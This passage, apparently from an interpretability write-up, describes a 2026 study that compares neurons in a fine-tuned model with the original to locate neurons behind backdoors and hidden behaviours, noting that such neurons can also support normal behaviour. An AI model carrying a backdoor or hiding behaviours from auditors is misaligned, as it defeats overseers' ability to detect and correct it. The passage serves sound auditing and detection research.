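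Clearer neurons can still help researchers check a ranking, because researchers can compare a neuron's score with what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model to look for the neurons behind backdoors and other behaviours that fine-tuning had added. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had learned in the original training, so a neuron correctly identified as part of a backdoor may also contribute to the model's normal behaviour, as in the intrusion-detection network in the fourth section.
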